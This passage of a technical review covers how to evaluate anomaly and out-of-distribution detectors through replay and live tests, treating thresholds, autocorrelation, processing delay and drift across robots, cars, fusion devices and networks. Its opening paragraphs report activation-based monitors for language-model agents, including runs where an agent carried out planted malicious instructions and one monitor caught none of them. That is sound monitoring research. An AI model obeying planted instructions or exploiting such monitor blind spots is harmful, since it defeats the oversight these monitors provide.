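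Even a much higher AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors for language-model agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions such as using software tools. The monitors read the model's internal activations. One monitor, which also used the text of the request, reached an AUROC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes requests. With a threshold chosen to keep false alarms within 5%, it detected 64% of the high-stakes requests.

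Part of that shortfall comes from how Gao set the threshold. The procedure required 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within the budget. With only 69 normal examples for calibration, the only threshold that met this requirement was the highest score among them. In the test, the monitor flagged only 0.66% of the normal requests, leaving most of the budget unused. More calibration data might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

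Thresholds can also produce more false alarms than intended. In saved runs of an agent that encountered planted malicious instructions, Gao's thresholds for a 10% false-alarm budget produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% with two monitors. A third monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts, but at a threshold meant for a 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. In an exploratory test on another task, Gao retrained a monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so a developer selecting by AUROC would have kept the original, but at the 10% budget the retrained monitor detected more cases and raised fewer false alarms.

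### Waiting for more evidence

Sequential detectors reduce false alarms by combining evidence from several frames. This works better when each frame adds more new information. Neighbouring frames add little, because whatever makes one normal frame look odd, such as glare on the lens, is usually still there in the next.

Autocorrelation, the correlation between a series and its own earlier values, measures this. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) found correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 between consecutive values in real data streams used to test forecasting models. In these streams, 11 to 62 consecutive values carried roughly as much information as one independent value. An hour of video with the same correlations would carry only as much information as about 600 to 3,300 independent frames.

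The simplest sequential method is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm after a set number of flagged frames in a row. Suppose a detector flags 5% of normal frames, or 1,800 an hour. If frames were flagged independently, a three-frame rule would raise about four alarms an hour. Now suppose a flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The same 1,800 frames then form about 180 runs averaging ten frames each, and the three-frame rule raises about 146 alarms an hour.

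To reach one false alarm an hour, the rule would need four flags in a row on independent frames, which takes 0.3 seconds. On the correlated frames it would need 51, which takes five seconds. A car at 10 metres per second travels 50 metres in that time.

A persistence rule also starts again after every unflagged frame, however high the scores around it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total instead. Let $z_t$ be the score at frame $t$ after subtracting the normal mean and dividing by the normal standard deviation. The total starts at zero and follows

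$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$, often 0.5, makes the total drift down towards zero in normal conditions. The maximum stops it from falling below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm.

If the abnormal condition raises the average score to 1.5 and $k$ is 0.5, the total grows by about one per frame. A threshold of 5 gives a delay of about five frames, and a threshold of 10 gives about ten. For independent, normally distributed scores, the average time to a false alarm is roughly $e^{2kh}/(2k^2)$ frames. At 10 frames a second, that is 30 seconds for the lower threshold and 73 minutes for the higher one. Raising the threshold from 5 to 10 therefore adds about half a second of delay and makes false alarms almost 150 times rarer.

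Correlated scores weaken this trade. For a related test that looks for a single change in a finished recording, *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) shows that correlation multiplies the variance of the test statistics by about

$$1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\rho_j,$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between scores $j$ steps apart. If it starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a tenth with each step, the variance is 19 times as large, and a threshold chosen for independent scores gives far too many alarms. One remedy is to set the threshold by simulation. *Coupling Precipitation Forecasting and Early Warning with Reverse-Martingale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), a study of drought and heavy-rain warnings, assembles artificial normal records from 90-day blocks of real ones, which preserves most of the correlation. It then picks the value of $h$ that gives the desired average time between false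 alarms.

A formal guarantee doesn't help when its assumptions fail. *The Premise Is the Problem* ran four monitors on 180 fault-free recorded runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, each monitor should in theory have raised alarms in at most nine runs on average, but every monitor raised one in all 180. Switching to another family of sequential detectors may not solve the problem. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), one such family raised alarms in all 135 replayed runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends publishing the raw number of alarms on clean data next to any guarantee, which takes little effort and would expose such failures immediately.

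Combining frames cannot help if the score carries no signal. *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026) tried to predict loss of traction from recorded vehicle data. Its prediction model's errors were autocorrelated for all 19 drivers. The monitor raised between 340 and 456 flags per driver on average, depending on window length, and almost none of them were correct at any length.

### Recognising the recording

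Suppose a team records normal drives in June and drives with a faulty sensor in November. A detector could separate the two sets by detecting bare trees rather than the fault. Fitting the detector only to normal data doesn't prevent this, because the whole November recording, including the hours before the fault, differs from the June data.

Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, looked for this effect in tests of systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial equipment. Their main dataset contains a 52-hour recording without attacks and a 21-hour recording with 32 attack actions, both from a test installation that controls a simulated chemical reactor. The detectors used four kinds of data: activity on the supervising computer, activity on the controller, network traffic, and physical measurements from the reactor.

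The first comparison was between normal data and the part of the attack recording from before the first attack. Neither contains an attack, so the detectors should not have been able to tell them apart. Yet detectors using the three kinds of computer data did so with AUROCs between 0.944 and 0.998, and those using the physical measurements with an AUROC of about 0.77.

They then scored the same attack periods against two different backgrounds. One was the separate normal recording, and the other was the attack-free time within the attack recording. They call the difference the cross-to-within gap:

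$$\Delta_{\mathrm{CW}} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{cross}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{within}}.$$

Because the detector and the attack periods stay the same, only the choice of background can produce a gap. The gap was positive for all four kinds of data and reached 0.54 for a detector that combined the three kinds of computer data. The ranking also reversed, with network traffic giving the best single detector against the separate recording and physical measurements giving the best one within the attack recording.

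The gap doesn't prove that the detectors learned only the recording. An attack's effects may outlast its label, which would make the supposedly normal time around it look abnormal and lower the second AUROC. The gap barely changed when Ozbek and colleagues excluded 5 to 15 minutes around each attack, but longer effects remain possible. They also tried to match periods with similar reactor conditions but could not find any that were close enough. On a second industrial dataset the gaps were much smaller, and for two of the four attack files the sign of the gap depended on which normal recording they used. The size of the effect therefore has to be measured in each dataset.

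The study also shows how the rule for counting detections can inflate a score. A detector that combined all four kinds of data was credited with detecting 96.3% of the attacks when any overlap with an alarm counted, but only 12.3% when each alarm could count for only one attack. The detector raised an average of 1.3 alarms per test, and the longest alarm lasted 3.8 hours and covered several attacks. Although 1.4% of the normal calibration periods exceeded its threshold, the detector was in alarm for 93–95% of the time outside attacks.

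When the abnormal condition begins partway through a recording, the normal and abnormal data share the same background, which avoids the main problem. One way to make such recordings is to inject faults into a run, as Mittag and colleagues did.

### Two current sequential detectors

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor the part of a self-driving system that predicts where nearby road users will go. Its prediction errors switch between a low level in routine traffic and a high level in complicated traffic, even when nothing is wrong. A plain CUSUM on the errors could raise a false alarm at such a switch. Guo and Su's method, DC-MMD, compares pairs of consecutive errors with pairs from normal driving, so it allows for ordinary switching but can respond when the pattern of switching changes.

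DC-MMD groups the errors into blocks of 50 steps. For each block $j$, it computes a distance $D_j$ between the block's pairs and the normal ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It then applies a CUSUM to these distances:

$$W_j = \max(0,\; W_{j-1} + D_j - \zeta),$$

where $\zeta$ is an allowance set to the average distance for normal blocks. The alarm comes when $W_j$ exceeds a threshold.

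The tests used three sets of recorded traffic: one from US highways, one from Boston and Singapore, and one from Beijing. Guo and Su created the abnormal cases by shifting recorded paths by half a metre on average and at most one metre. These shifts raised the average prediction error by 148%. At comparable false-alarm levels, DC-MMD's detection delay was 15–35% shorter than that of the best competing sequential method. In a separate test where the detectors had no information about the errors after the change, a CUSUM variant with a well-chosen assumed shift was about as fast as DC-MMD, with a delay of 16.4 steps against DC-MMD's 16.7.

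These delays are hard to translate into seconds on the road. Guo and Su give the average time to a false alarm in several comparisons as "about 2" or "about 1", without a unit. The algorithm as printed can raise an alarm only at the end of a 50-step block, which doesn't fit a worst-case delay of 17 steps. The delay formula also leaves out the wait before an error can be measured. For example, the average error of a three-second forecast is unknown until the three seconds have passed. The ranking of the methods is more informative, since all of them processed the same errors. Guo and Su leave connecting the detectors to a fallback for future work, so none of the alarms changed how a vehicle drove.

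In *STREAM-OOD*, a 2026 workshop paper, Khalili, Bardey and Smyth used far longer recordings, totaling 1,440 hours, from traffic cameras at 30 intersections in New York City. They marked 679 abnormal events, ranging from a lens partly covered for three minutes to construction work that lasted more than twelve hours. Many of the events were real, including rain, snow and unusual vehicles, but the researchers added some artificial lens coverings and camera tilts.

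STREAM-OOD estimates, at every frame, the probability that a new regime has just begun. Standard versions of this approach assume that a change is equally likely at any moment. STREAM-OOD instead uses a small neural network, trained on marked changes, to adjust that likelihood according to the current score, its rate of change and its recent average.

| Method | Delay (frames) | False alarms per hour | Alarms per event |
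|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| STREAM-OOD | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

When Khalili and colleagues trained the small network on 20 intersections and tested it on the other ten, the delay rose only to 3.2 frames and the false alarms to 1.7 an hour. This is better evidence of transfer than most replay studies offer, but even 1.6 false alarms an hour would mean about 38 a day from one camera in normal conditions. The counting rules are also lenient, because an alarm that starts long before an event and continues into it doesn't count as false, and the event then has a delay of zero.

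Both teams tested only on recordings, but that matters less for STREAM-OOD because its alarms don't change what a traffic camera records next. Its hourly counts therefore remain valid after the first alarm. DC-MMD's alarms would make a car slow down or change its plan, so its recordings are valid only up to the first alarm.

### When still images understate a detector

Tests on stored data can also make a detector look worse than it is. In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, Dumitru and Spînu (2026) built a fire and smoke detector that filters candidates by confidence, size and colour. On video, a candidate must also persist over several consecutive frames.

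On 4,306 still images, the filters reduced false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9% but also cut detection from 89.7% to 53.6%, a loss that seemed too large for the gain. On 49 video clips, the full system detected 23 of 24 fires, compared with all 24 without the checks, and reduced the number of harmless clips with a false alarm from 13 of 25 to one.

| Test | Detected, without checks | Detected, with checks | False alarms, without checks | False alarms, with checks |
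|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 89.7% | 53.6% | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| Video clips | 100% | 96% | 52% | 4% |

A fire stays in view for many frames, so the system can reject it in some and still confirm it from others, whereas a still image gives the system only one chance. False detections caused by steam or clouds are often brief, so the persistence check can remove them from video, but the check needs more than one frame. A developer who tested only on still images might well have discarded the filters.

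The size of the improvement is uncertain because the images and clips come from different datasets, and one false alarm in 25 clips is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The persistence check also adds delay, which the clip scores don't include. Still, the comparison shows that a fixed split can overstate or understate the performance of a detector that uses memory, and that replaying video is enough to correct the error.

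### What a good replay study can settle

A strong replay study would use long recordings in which the abnormal condition begins partway through. It would fix the threshold on earlier recordings, count alarms per hour, credit each alarm with detecting at most one event, and include some sites not used in development. Khalili and colleagues come close to this design, except in their counting rules.

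Replay is exact up to the first alarm, so a study on recorded data can rule out a detector that raises a false alarm within minutes on most normal drives. It can also compare two detectors on identical frames. If a detector only notifies an operator, and the operator's response doesn't change what the sensors record, the study can measure the alarm rate over the whole recording and the detection delay for every event.

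If a vehicle is designed to brake when the detector raises an alarm, replaying a recorded crash can show that the alarm came two seconds before the vehicle hit an obstacle, but not whether braking then would have prevented the collision. Most replay studies also leave processing time out of the delays they report.

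## Tests on running hardware, with processing time counted

Leaving out processing time changes the reported delay very little if a detector takes a millisecond per frame, but a great deal if it takes a second. A tester can sometimes correct the delay without a live test by measuring how long the detector takes on the computer it will run on, then timestamping each output in the replay with the moment it would have been ready.

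### Scoring the latest finished output

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, turned this idea into a scoring rule that they call streaming accuracy. They developed it for object detection, the task of drawing a labelled box around each car or pedestrian, but it works for any program that processes single frames:

1. Play the recording at its original speed. The program can use any frame that has already arrived, and it can skip frames.
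2. Store each output with the time at which the program finished it.
3. At every frame time, take the latest output that the program has already finished, however old the image behind it.
4. Compare that output with the true state of the world at that frame time, using the usual measure for the task.

Let $y_i$ be the true state at frame time $t_i$, and let $\hat{y}_j$ be an output finished at time $s_j$. The streaming score is then

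$$L_{\text{streaming}} = L\big(\{(y_i,\hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)})\}\big), \qquad \varphi(t) = \arg\max_{j:\,s_j<t} s_j.$$

Offline scoring compares each output with the world as it was when the camera took the image, so a slow program loses nothing.

Li and colleagues applied the streaming rule to driving video with 30 frames a second. An accurate object detector that needed 0.7 seconds per frame had an average precision (a score from 0 to 100) of 38.0 offline but 6.2 under the rule. A detector fast enough to keep up with the camera scored 6.0 because it made too many mistakes. The best compromise between speed and accuracy took 57 milliseconds per frame and scored 12.0. The score rose to 17.8 when they forecast how far each box would have moved and chose the detector again to work with the forecasts. Simulating unlimited graphics processors raised it only to 20.3.

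Some of the improvement came from leaving the processor idle. Suppose frames arrive every 33 milliseconds and the detector needs 60 to process one. If it starts on the newest frame as soon as it is free, that frame is often about to be replaced, and the output in use when each frame arrives is 107 milliseconds old on average. If it waits for the next frame before starting, the average age falls to 83 milliseconds.

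These figures are from 2020, and methods that allow for the delay have since recovered much of the loss. *Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that kept about 80% of its offline score on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer built for robots and vehicles. The system predicts each object's path and uses it to correct the last output until the next one is ready. At 1.8 frames a second, it had a mean average precision of 35.3%, compared with 33.4% for a model that software had accelerated to 3.4 frames a second.

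Besides the loss from stale outputs, Peng and colleagues found that models trained on evenly spaced frames become less accurate when slow processing makes the spacing irregular. An OOD detector with memory could lose accuracy in the same way. For example, a detector that measures image motion would register more motion between frames if it skipped the ones in between. Replaying every frame would then test it on inputs it won't get in deployment.

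The large drop in average precision doesn't apply directly to OOD detectors. A box drawn 0.7 seconds ago is in the wrong place if the car has moved, but a snowstorm lasts for many minutes, so an old alarm about it is still correct. Processing time would hardly change per-frame error rates over a long storm. Almost all of its effect comes at the start of the abnormal condition, when it adds to the detection delay.

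### Forty runs toward an obstacle

Yuhas and colleagues measured this cost in their 2021 experiment with a real Duckiebot. The robot carried a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap single-board computer that ran both the lane-following program and the OOD detector. The detector was a variational autoencoder, a network that describes each image $x$ by a set of probability distributions (30 in this case). Training pushes the distributions for normal images towards a fixed reference distribution. The score adds up how far they are from the reference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

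$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{i \in Z} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_i \mid x)\,\|\,p(z_i)\big),$$

where $q(z_i \mid x)$ is the $i$-th distribution for the image, $p(z_i)$ is the reference, and $Z$ contains the distributions that respond most to abnormal conditions.

The team trained the network on 2,350 street images from a public driving dataset. They then collected 1,240 images on the Duckiebot's track, and used half to fine-tune the network and half for calibration. An image counted as normal if the lane ahead was clear. They set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores for normal images, so the detector flagged roughly one normal image in five.

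In each run, the robot started 70 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it. An alarm set the wheel speeds to zero. The camera delivered 30 images a second. Whenever the detector was free, it took the newest image and dropped the rest. Its median execution time was 0.542 seconds (the paper prints "542sec", evidently meaning milliseconds), so it processed about one image in sixteen. Over 40 runs, ten with each of four obstacles, the detector executed 288 times, between two and eleven times per run.

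In each of the 40 runs, the camera captured an image before the robot reached the obstacle that later scored above the threshold. A tester who dated alarms by capture time would therefore report 40 successes, but the robot stopped in time in only 35 runs. In the other five, the result was ready only after the collision.

| Collision | Second-to-last execution (s) | Last execution (s) | Total (s) |
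|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.202 | 1.328 | 2.530 |
| 2 | 0.721 | 0.846 | 1.567 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.830 | 1.715 |
| 4 | 0.664 | 0.621 | 1.285 |
| 5 | 0.747 | 1.073 | 1.820 |

All ten execution times were longer than the median. In some of the collisions, the camera had captured the decisive image earlier than in runs that ended safely. Passing images and stop commands between programs took very little time, so Yuhas and colleagues attribute the delays to the operating system, which gave the detector no guaranteed share of the processor. Li and colleagues could ignore variation in runtimes because it barely changed their scores, but on the Duckiebot it probably determined the outcome of several runs.

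The result of 40 out of 40 overstates the detector's accuracy as well as its speed. With a threshold this low, a detector that couldn't recognise obstacles at all would flag at least one of seven independent images in about 79% of runs. Every run had an obstacle, so the experiment didn't measure the rate of needless stops on a clear track. Two of the 35 stops came more than 60 centimetres from the obstacle, almost at the starting line and outside the zone where the researchers considered a stop necessary. The stopping rate is also uncertain because there were few runs, and its 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 96%.

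None of this affects the difference between 40 and 35, because both figures come from the same scores from the same runs. Since a recording is exact up to the first alarm, a replay with the measured execution times and the same dropped frames would have reproduced the five late alarms.

### How late an alarm can be

Suppose a hazard appears just after the detector has taken a frame. That frame doesn't show the hazard, but the detector still spends its full execution time $e_1$ on it. It then takes the newest frame, which does show the hazard, and needs a further $e_2$ before it can raise the alarm. The alarm can thus come up to two execution times after the hazard appears, even if the detector recognises it in the first frame that shows it. Peng and colleagues note the same factor of two for object detection. At speed $v$, the vehicle travels

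$$d = v\,(e_1 + e_2) + b$$

before it stops, where $b$ is the braking distance plus whatever the vehicle covers during smaller delays, such as the wait for the next camera frame.

In the first collision, the detector's last two executions took 1.20 and 1.33 seconds. At an illustrative speed of 0.2 metres per second, the robot would travel 0.51 metres in that time, out of the 0.70 metres it started with. During two executions of median length, it would travel 0.22 metres. A car moving at 10 metres per second with the same detector and computer would travel about 25 metres in the first case and 11 metres in the second.

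The formula also gives a speed limit. If the robot must stop within 0.3 metres and an execution can take 1.33 seconds, it can't drive faster than 0.11 metres per second, even if it brakes instantly.

If every execution takes the same time $e$ and the hazard appears at a random moment, the delay lies between $e$ and $2e$ and averages $1.5e$. If execution times vary, using the median as $e$ can underestimate the delay. Suppose nine executions in ten take 0.5 seconds and the tenth takes 1.5 seconds. The median is 0.5 seconds, but the long executions fill 25% of the time, so a hazard has a one-in-four chance of appearing during one.

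Persistence rules multiply the delay. A rule that needs $k$ flagged frames in a row can take up to $k+1$ executions, because one may already be under way when the hazard appears. At 0.54 seconds per execution, a three-frame rule can take 2.2 seconds, or 0.43 metres of travel at the illustrative speed. In a replay that processes all 30 frames a second, the same rule appears to add only about a tenth of a second.

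### Sharing a computer

Lowering the threshold or driving more slowly would have given the 2021 robot more time. Yuhas and colleagues estimated from their logged scores and speeds that lower thresholds would have stopped the robot further from the obstacle, but would also have caused more stops outside the zone where one was needed.

In their 2022 follow-up, Yuhas and Easwaran changed the hardware and the detector instead. The new Duckiebot had a Jetson Nano computer, with an operating system patched to give urgent tasks more predictable timing. They used an automatic search to choose the detector's image size and other settings, and timed the candidates on the robot's computer. The selected detector used images of 60 by 80 pixels, took 53 milliseconds on average and had an F1 score of 0.97. (F1 combines the share of abnormal cases detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1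 is perfect.) A version with smaller images was only nine milliseconds faster and scored 0.43, while one with larger images took 70 milliseconds and scored 0.90.

In the demonstration with confetti as snow, the detector always responded within 800 milliseconds, and the robot stopped before it hit anything or left the road. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot would travel 16 centimetres in that time. The demonstration shows that the approach can work on a small robot, but Yuhas and Easwaran don't report how many runs they made, so there is no success rate to compare with the earlier 87.5%.

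The 800-millisecond limit is fifteen times the out-of-distribution detector's average execution time when it ran alone. On the robot, it shared the computer with the lane follower and an object detector, and all three slowed down. The lane follower still met its deadlines, but the object detector, which needed 163 milliseconds when it ran alone, slowed drastically. Yuhas and Easwaran think the processor was almost fully used and the memory had run out, forcing the computer to keep moving data between memory and storage.

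The slow object detector did no harm in the demonstration because it only drew boxes on a display. On a robot that relied on those boxes to avoid pedestrians, adding the OOD detector would have made driving more dangerous in normal conditions, even before it raised an alarm. Testers can't measure this slowdown by timing the OOD detector on an otherwise idle computer. They have to run everything the robot will run and time all of it, including the components the OOD detector is meant to protect.

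### Monitors for large robot policies

Many recent robots and experimental cars use vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and text and output movements. Some of the monitors for these models are also large networks, and can be far slower than the models they check.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) studies a driving model that produces a new plan ten times a second, along with a written explanation. Its monitors check whether the planned path matches the explanation, not whether the input is unfamiliar, but the timing problem is the same. Most of the monitors use a second model to judge the match, and the best versions also give that model the path's position relative to the lane. The table lists three of these and a simple rule-based monitor, with F1 scores from 100 recorded plans.

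| Monitor | Median time per check | Plans checked by one copy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 2.1 ms | all | 0.38 |
| Jev 1.14 | 102 ms | nearly all | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 1 in 38 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 1 in 305 | 0.71 |

Jev 1.14 is much faster than the other two models because it outputs a probability for each possible answer instead of generating text. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 0.82, but Yu and colleagues have no timings for it because they sent their requests in batches.

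Each plan covers the next 6.4 seconds. DeepSeek typically returns its verdict more than halfway through that period, after the car has replaced the plan dozens of times. Qwen typically returns its verdict 24 seconds after the period ends. A developer could check every plan by running many copies of either model in parallel, but each verdict would be just as late. Checking every plan may be unnecessary because consecutive plans overlap, but Yu and colleagues do not specify how often checks are needed.

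They also tried a persistence rule with Qwen on 92 of the recorded plans. Requiring two flagged plans in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%. The two plans were a tenth of a second apart, and a single copy of Qwen would need about a minute to check both. The monitor as tested therefore couldn't keep up with this car, though the rule may still be useful with a faster judge. Yu and colleagues point out that none of their alarms affected the driving.

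A monitor can avoid nearly all of this delay by reusing computations the policy has already made. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear formula that uses a robot policy's internal activations to estimate how much of the task remains. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the usual schedule. Each check takes 0.026 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, after the policy has finished its own computation. Robometer, a separate four-billion-parameter model that estimates progress from video, takes 550 milliseconds. A robot whose policy chose ten actions a second would take five or six actions during one Robometer check.

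In simulation, the probe and Robometer separated failed runs from successful ones about equally well. The probe's AUROC was 0.909, and Robometer's was 0.922 after extra training that included failed runs. In failed runs, the probe raised its alarm on average 60% of the way through, and Robometer at 56%. In a 30-second task, Robometer would therefore be 1.2 seconds ahead. These times appear to leave out processing, and two Robometer checks take 1.1 seconds, so in the worst case its lead would almost disappear.

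Bhardwaj and colleagues also evaluated the monitors on 120 runs of a real robot arm, where the probe's AUROC for individual moments was 0.78. This test was still a replay, because they scored the monitors on a hand-labeled dataset of the recorded runs.

### Crash detectors in computer networks

Engineers who build distributed computer systems also choose between replay and live tests. A crash detector monitors regular "heartbeat" messages from another computer and reports a suspected crash when they stop. A short waiting time lets it detect crashes quickly but also causes false alarms when the network is slow.

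In *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026) compared thirteen such detectors on PlanetLab, a shared research network, using four computers in Sweden, Poland and Belgium. They replayed 24-hour recordings of heartbeats to ten of the detectors and ran the other three live. To simulate a crash in replay, they hid all further messages sent by one computer.

Replaying these recordings can't faithfully test the three live detectors. Two of them send probes and wait for replies, which a recording of heartbeats doesn't contain. The third includes its own suspicions in its messages, and other computers use them, which changes what those computers conclude and send back. These detectors influence their inputs from the start, so a live run would differ from the recording even before the first alarm.

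No detector was tested both live and on replayed streams. One of the live detectors, S-AFD, made over 80% fewer false suspicions than the next-best detector when heartbeats or probes came 100 times a second and detection could take up to half a second. The other two live detectors made far more false suspicions at that rate, and all three made fewer when messages came ten times a second. Wang and colleagues suggest that at the higher rate, scheduling delays in the computers and delays in the network are large compared with the 10-millisecond gap between messages. They can't separate these effects from the quality of the algorithms, because the replayed detectors didn't compete for processor time.

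Each live configuration also ran for only about two hours, whereas each replayed configuration covered a full day. One 24-hour recording contained a single 219.7-second gap without heartbeats, which raised the share of time with a wrong verdict to about 0.1%, from 0.03% in comparable recordings. A gap that occurs once a day has about a one-in-twelve chance of starting in a given two-hour run, so most live runs would miss it.

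Wang and colleagues recorded heartbeats during the live runs. If they had also run one of the ordinary heartbeat detectors live during those hours, they could have replayed the same heartbeats to it afterwards. Any difference between the two results would have come from running live, since the algorithm and the heartbeats would have been the same.

### A fusion predictor scored both ways

*A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both a recorded and a real-time score for one detector. The detector predicts disruptions in the EXL-50U, an experimental fusion device in China that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a disruption, the plasma loses confinement within milliseconds and can damage the device. The detector reads eight signals, such as the plasma's current, density and position, and is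 meant to trigger a valve that injects gas to soften the disruption. It learned from labelled disruptions, so it isn't purely an OOD detector, but like one, it raises an alarm when its output crosses a threshold.

| Test | Disruptions detected | Normal discharges with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded discharges, shuffled | 84.1% | 7.2% |
| Later discharges, in real time | 82.4% (42 of 51) | 16.5% (18 of 109) |

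The recorded test used 802 discharges (single runs of the machine), and the real-time test used 160 later ones. The detection rate hardly changed in the real-time test, but the false-alarm rate per discharge more than doubled. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce so large an increase.

Processing time can't explain much of the gap between the offline and real-time results. Going from measurement to output took more than a millisecond in only three of 10,000 timed samples. In the real-time test, Zhou and colleagues counted a disruption as detected only if the warning came at least 15 milliseconds ahead, so a delay of one millisecond would rarely matter. It's also not obvious how such a delay would cause false alarms.

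Drift is the more likely cause. For the recorded test, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the discharges before dividing them into training and test sets, so both sets contained discharges from every period of operation. They note that this gives better scores than dividing by date would. The real-time test used only discharges made after the training data, when operating conditions may have changed. If so, replaying those 160 discharges would produce nearly the same rise in false alarms, and the recorded test's lower figure is due more to which discharges it used than to its use of recordings.

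Injecting gas ends a discharge, so Zhou and colleagues could count 18 false alarms only if those alarms didn't open the valve. The predictor presumably ran in real time with its output disconnected from the valve. This tests its speed and its response to new conditions, but not the effect of its alarms.

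## Experiments comparing recorded and live control loops

A tester can add measured processing times to a replay and use newer recordings to check for drift, but a recording stays the same whatever the tested machine does. The most direct measurements of how much this matters come from tests of controllers, not detectors.

### Steering networks that passed on recordings and failed live

In 2021, Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online testing on three neural networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a public self-driving contest held in 2016. Each network takes images from a car's front camera and outputs a steering angle. Driving models have improved since then, so the failure rates are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because each network faced the same 90 simulated scenarios in both tests. The scenarios varied 32 properties, such as road shape, weather and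 speed, and together covered every pair of values.

For the offline test, the simulator drove the car along the road and stored each camera image with the steering angle the road required. The network then predicted an angle for each image, and the researchers averaged the size of its errors. In the live test, the network steered the car, and the researchers measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane.

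A network failed the offline test if its average error reached 2.5 degrees, and failed the live test if the car strayed by about a metre. The researchers chose the 2.5-degree threshold to match the one-metre limit. They calculated that at 30 kilometres an hour, an error of 2.5 degrees would carry the car a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

| Network | Passed both | Failed only live | Failed only offline | Failed both | Disagreement |
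|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

The offline test was more lenient in 150 of the 152 disagreements. The two exceptions were close to both thresholds and happened on roads too short for the car to stray further.

Ul Haq and colleagues stress that large offline errors led to live failures, which was true in 74 of 76 cases. But the networks failed 83% of all live runs, so even 76 runs picked at random would have included about 63 failures. More importantly, the offline test passed 150 of the 224 runs that failed live, or 67%.

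The main cause is that small errors accumulate. In one scenario, the network's error stayed below one degree on every stored image, yet when it steered the car itself, the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Each stored image showed the view from a correctly positioned car, regardless of the network's previous outputs. In a live run, a car that points one degree away from its lane at 30 kilometres an hour moves about 15 centimetres sideways every second, so it is about 1.5 metres off after ten seconds if the network doesn't correct it. The network also receives images from positions that the recordings don't contain, which can lead to further mistakes, as in the error-growth theorem of Ross and Bagnell.

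The exact disagreement rates depend on the thresholds. An error of 2.5 degrees moves the car one metre in 2.7 seconds if the car points that far away from its lane the whole time. If the front wheels are turned 2.5 degrees too far, the car follows a curve, and a typical family car would end up about four metres away in that time. The offline threshold may therefore have been too high, which would inflate the number of runs that failed only live. But Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving it would not change their conclusion. The rank correlation between the two measures, which needs no threshold, was also below 0.5 for all three networks (1 would mean that both tests put the scenarios in the same order).

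Both tests used the same simulator, so artificial-looking images can't explain the difference, but they may have affected how often Chauffeur failed. When the researchers paired simulated drives with similar stretches of real video, Autumn's and Komanda's average errors on simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of pairs. Chauffeur's errors were that close in only 66% of pairs, and in the rest it always did worse on the simulated images.

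Ul Haq and colleagues looked for rules to identify scenarios where the offline result is unreliable, which could save developers money by letting them run live tests only there. They used more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule that predicted agreement between the offline and live tests was right more than 71% of the time. The rules also didn't transfer between networks. On curved roads, the two tests disagreed in 95% of Autumn's scenarios but agreed in 55% of Chauffeur's.

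These experiments tested controllers, whose outputs move the car. Ul Haq and colleagues expect offline tests to be sufficient for a network that only warns the driver, because its outputs don't control the vehicle and its errors can't accumulate. They didn't test this, but it agrees with the first-alarm argument, at least until the driver reacts to a warning. The recordings would still have to come from the controller the detector will run with. Autumn, for example, strays from the centre of its lane, so a detector running with it would see the road from off-centre positions.

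### Recorded traffic that cannot brake

A recording that doesn't respond to a system's actions can also make the system look worse than it is. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned recorded city drives into three-dimensional scenes in which a driving program can steer its own car. At each step, their simulator produces the camera images and laser measurements that the car would get from its new position. They ran four driving programs in 55 scenes, starting each scene three times with small variations and letting it run for up to 12 seconds.

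The programs drove live in every run, and only the traffic differed. In some runs, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements exactly. In the rest, each vehicle followed its recorded path and speed until something blocked it, and then braked. Li and colleagues counted a collision as the tested car's fault unless that car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

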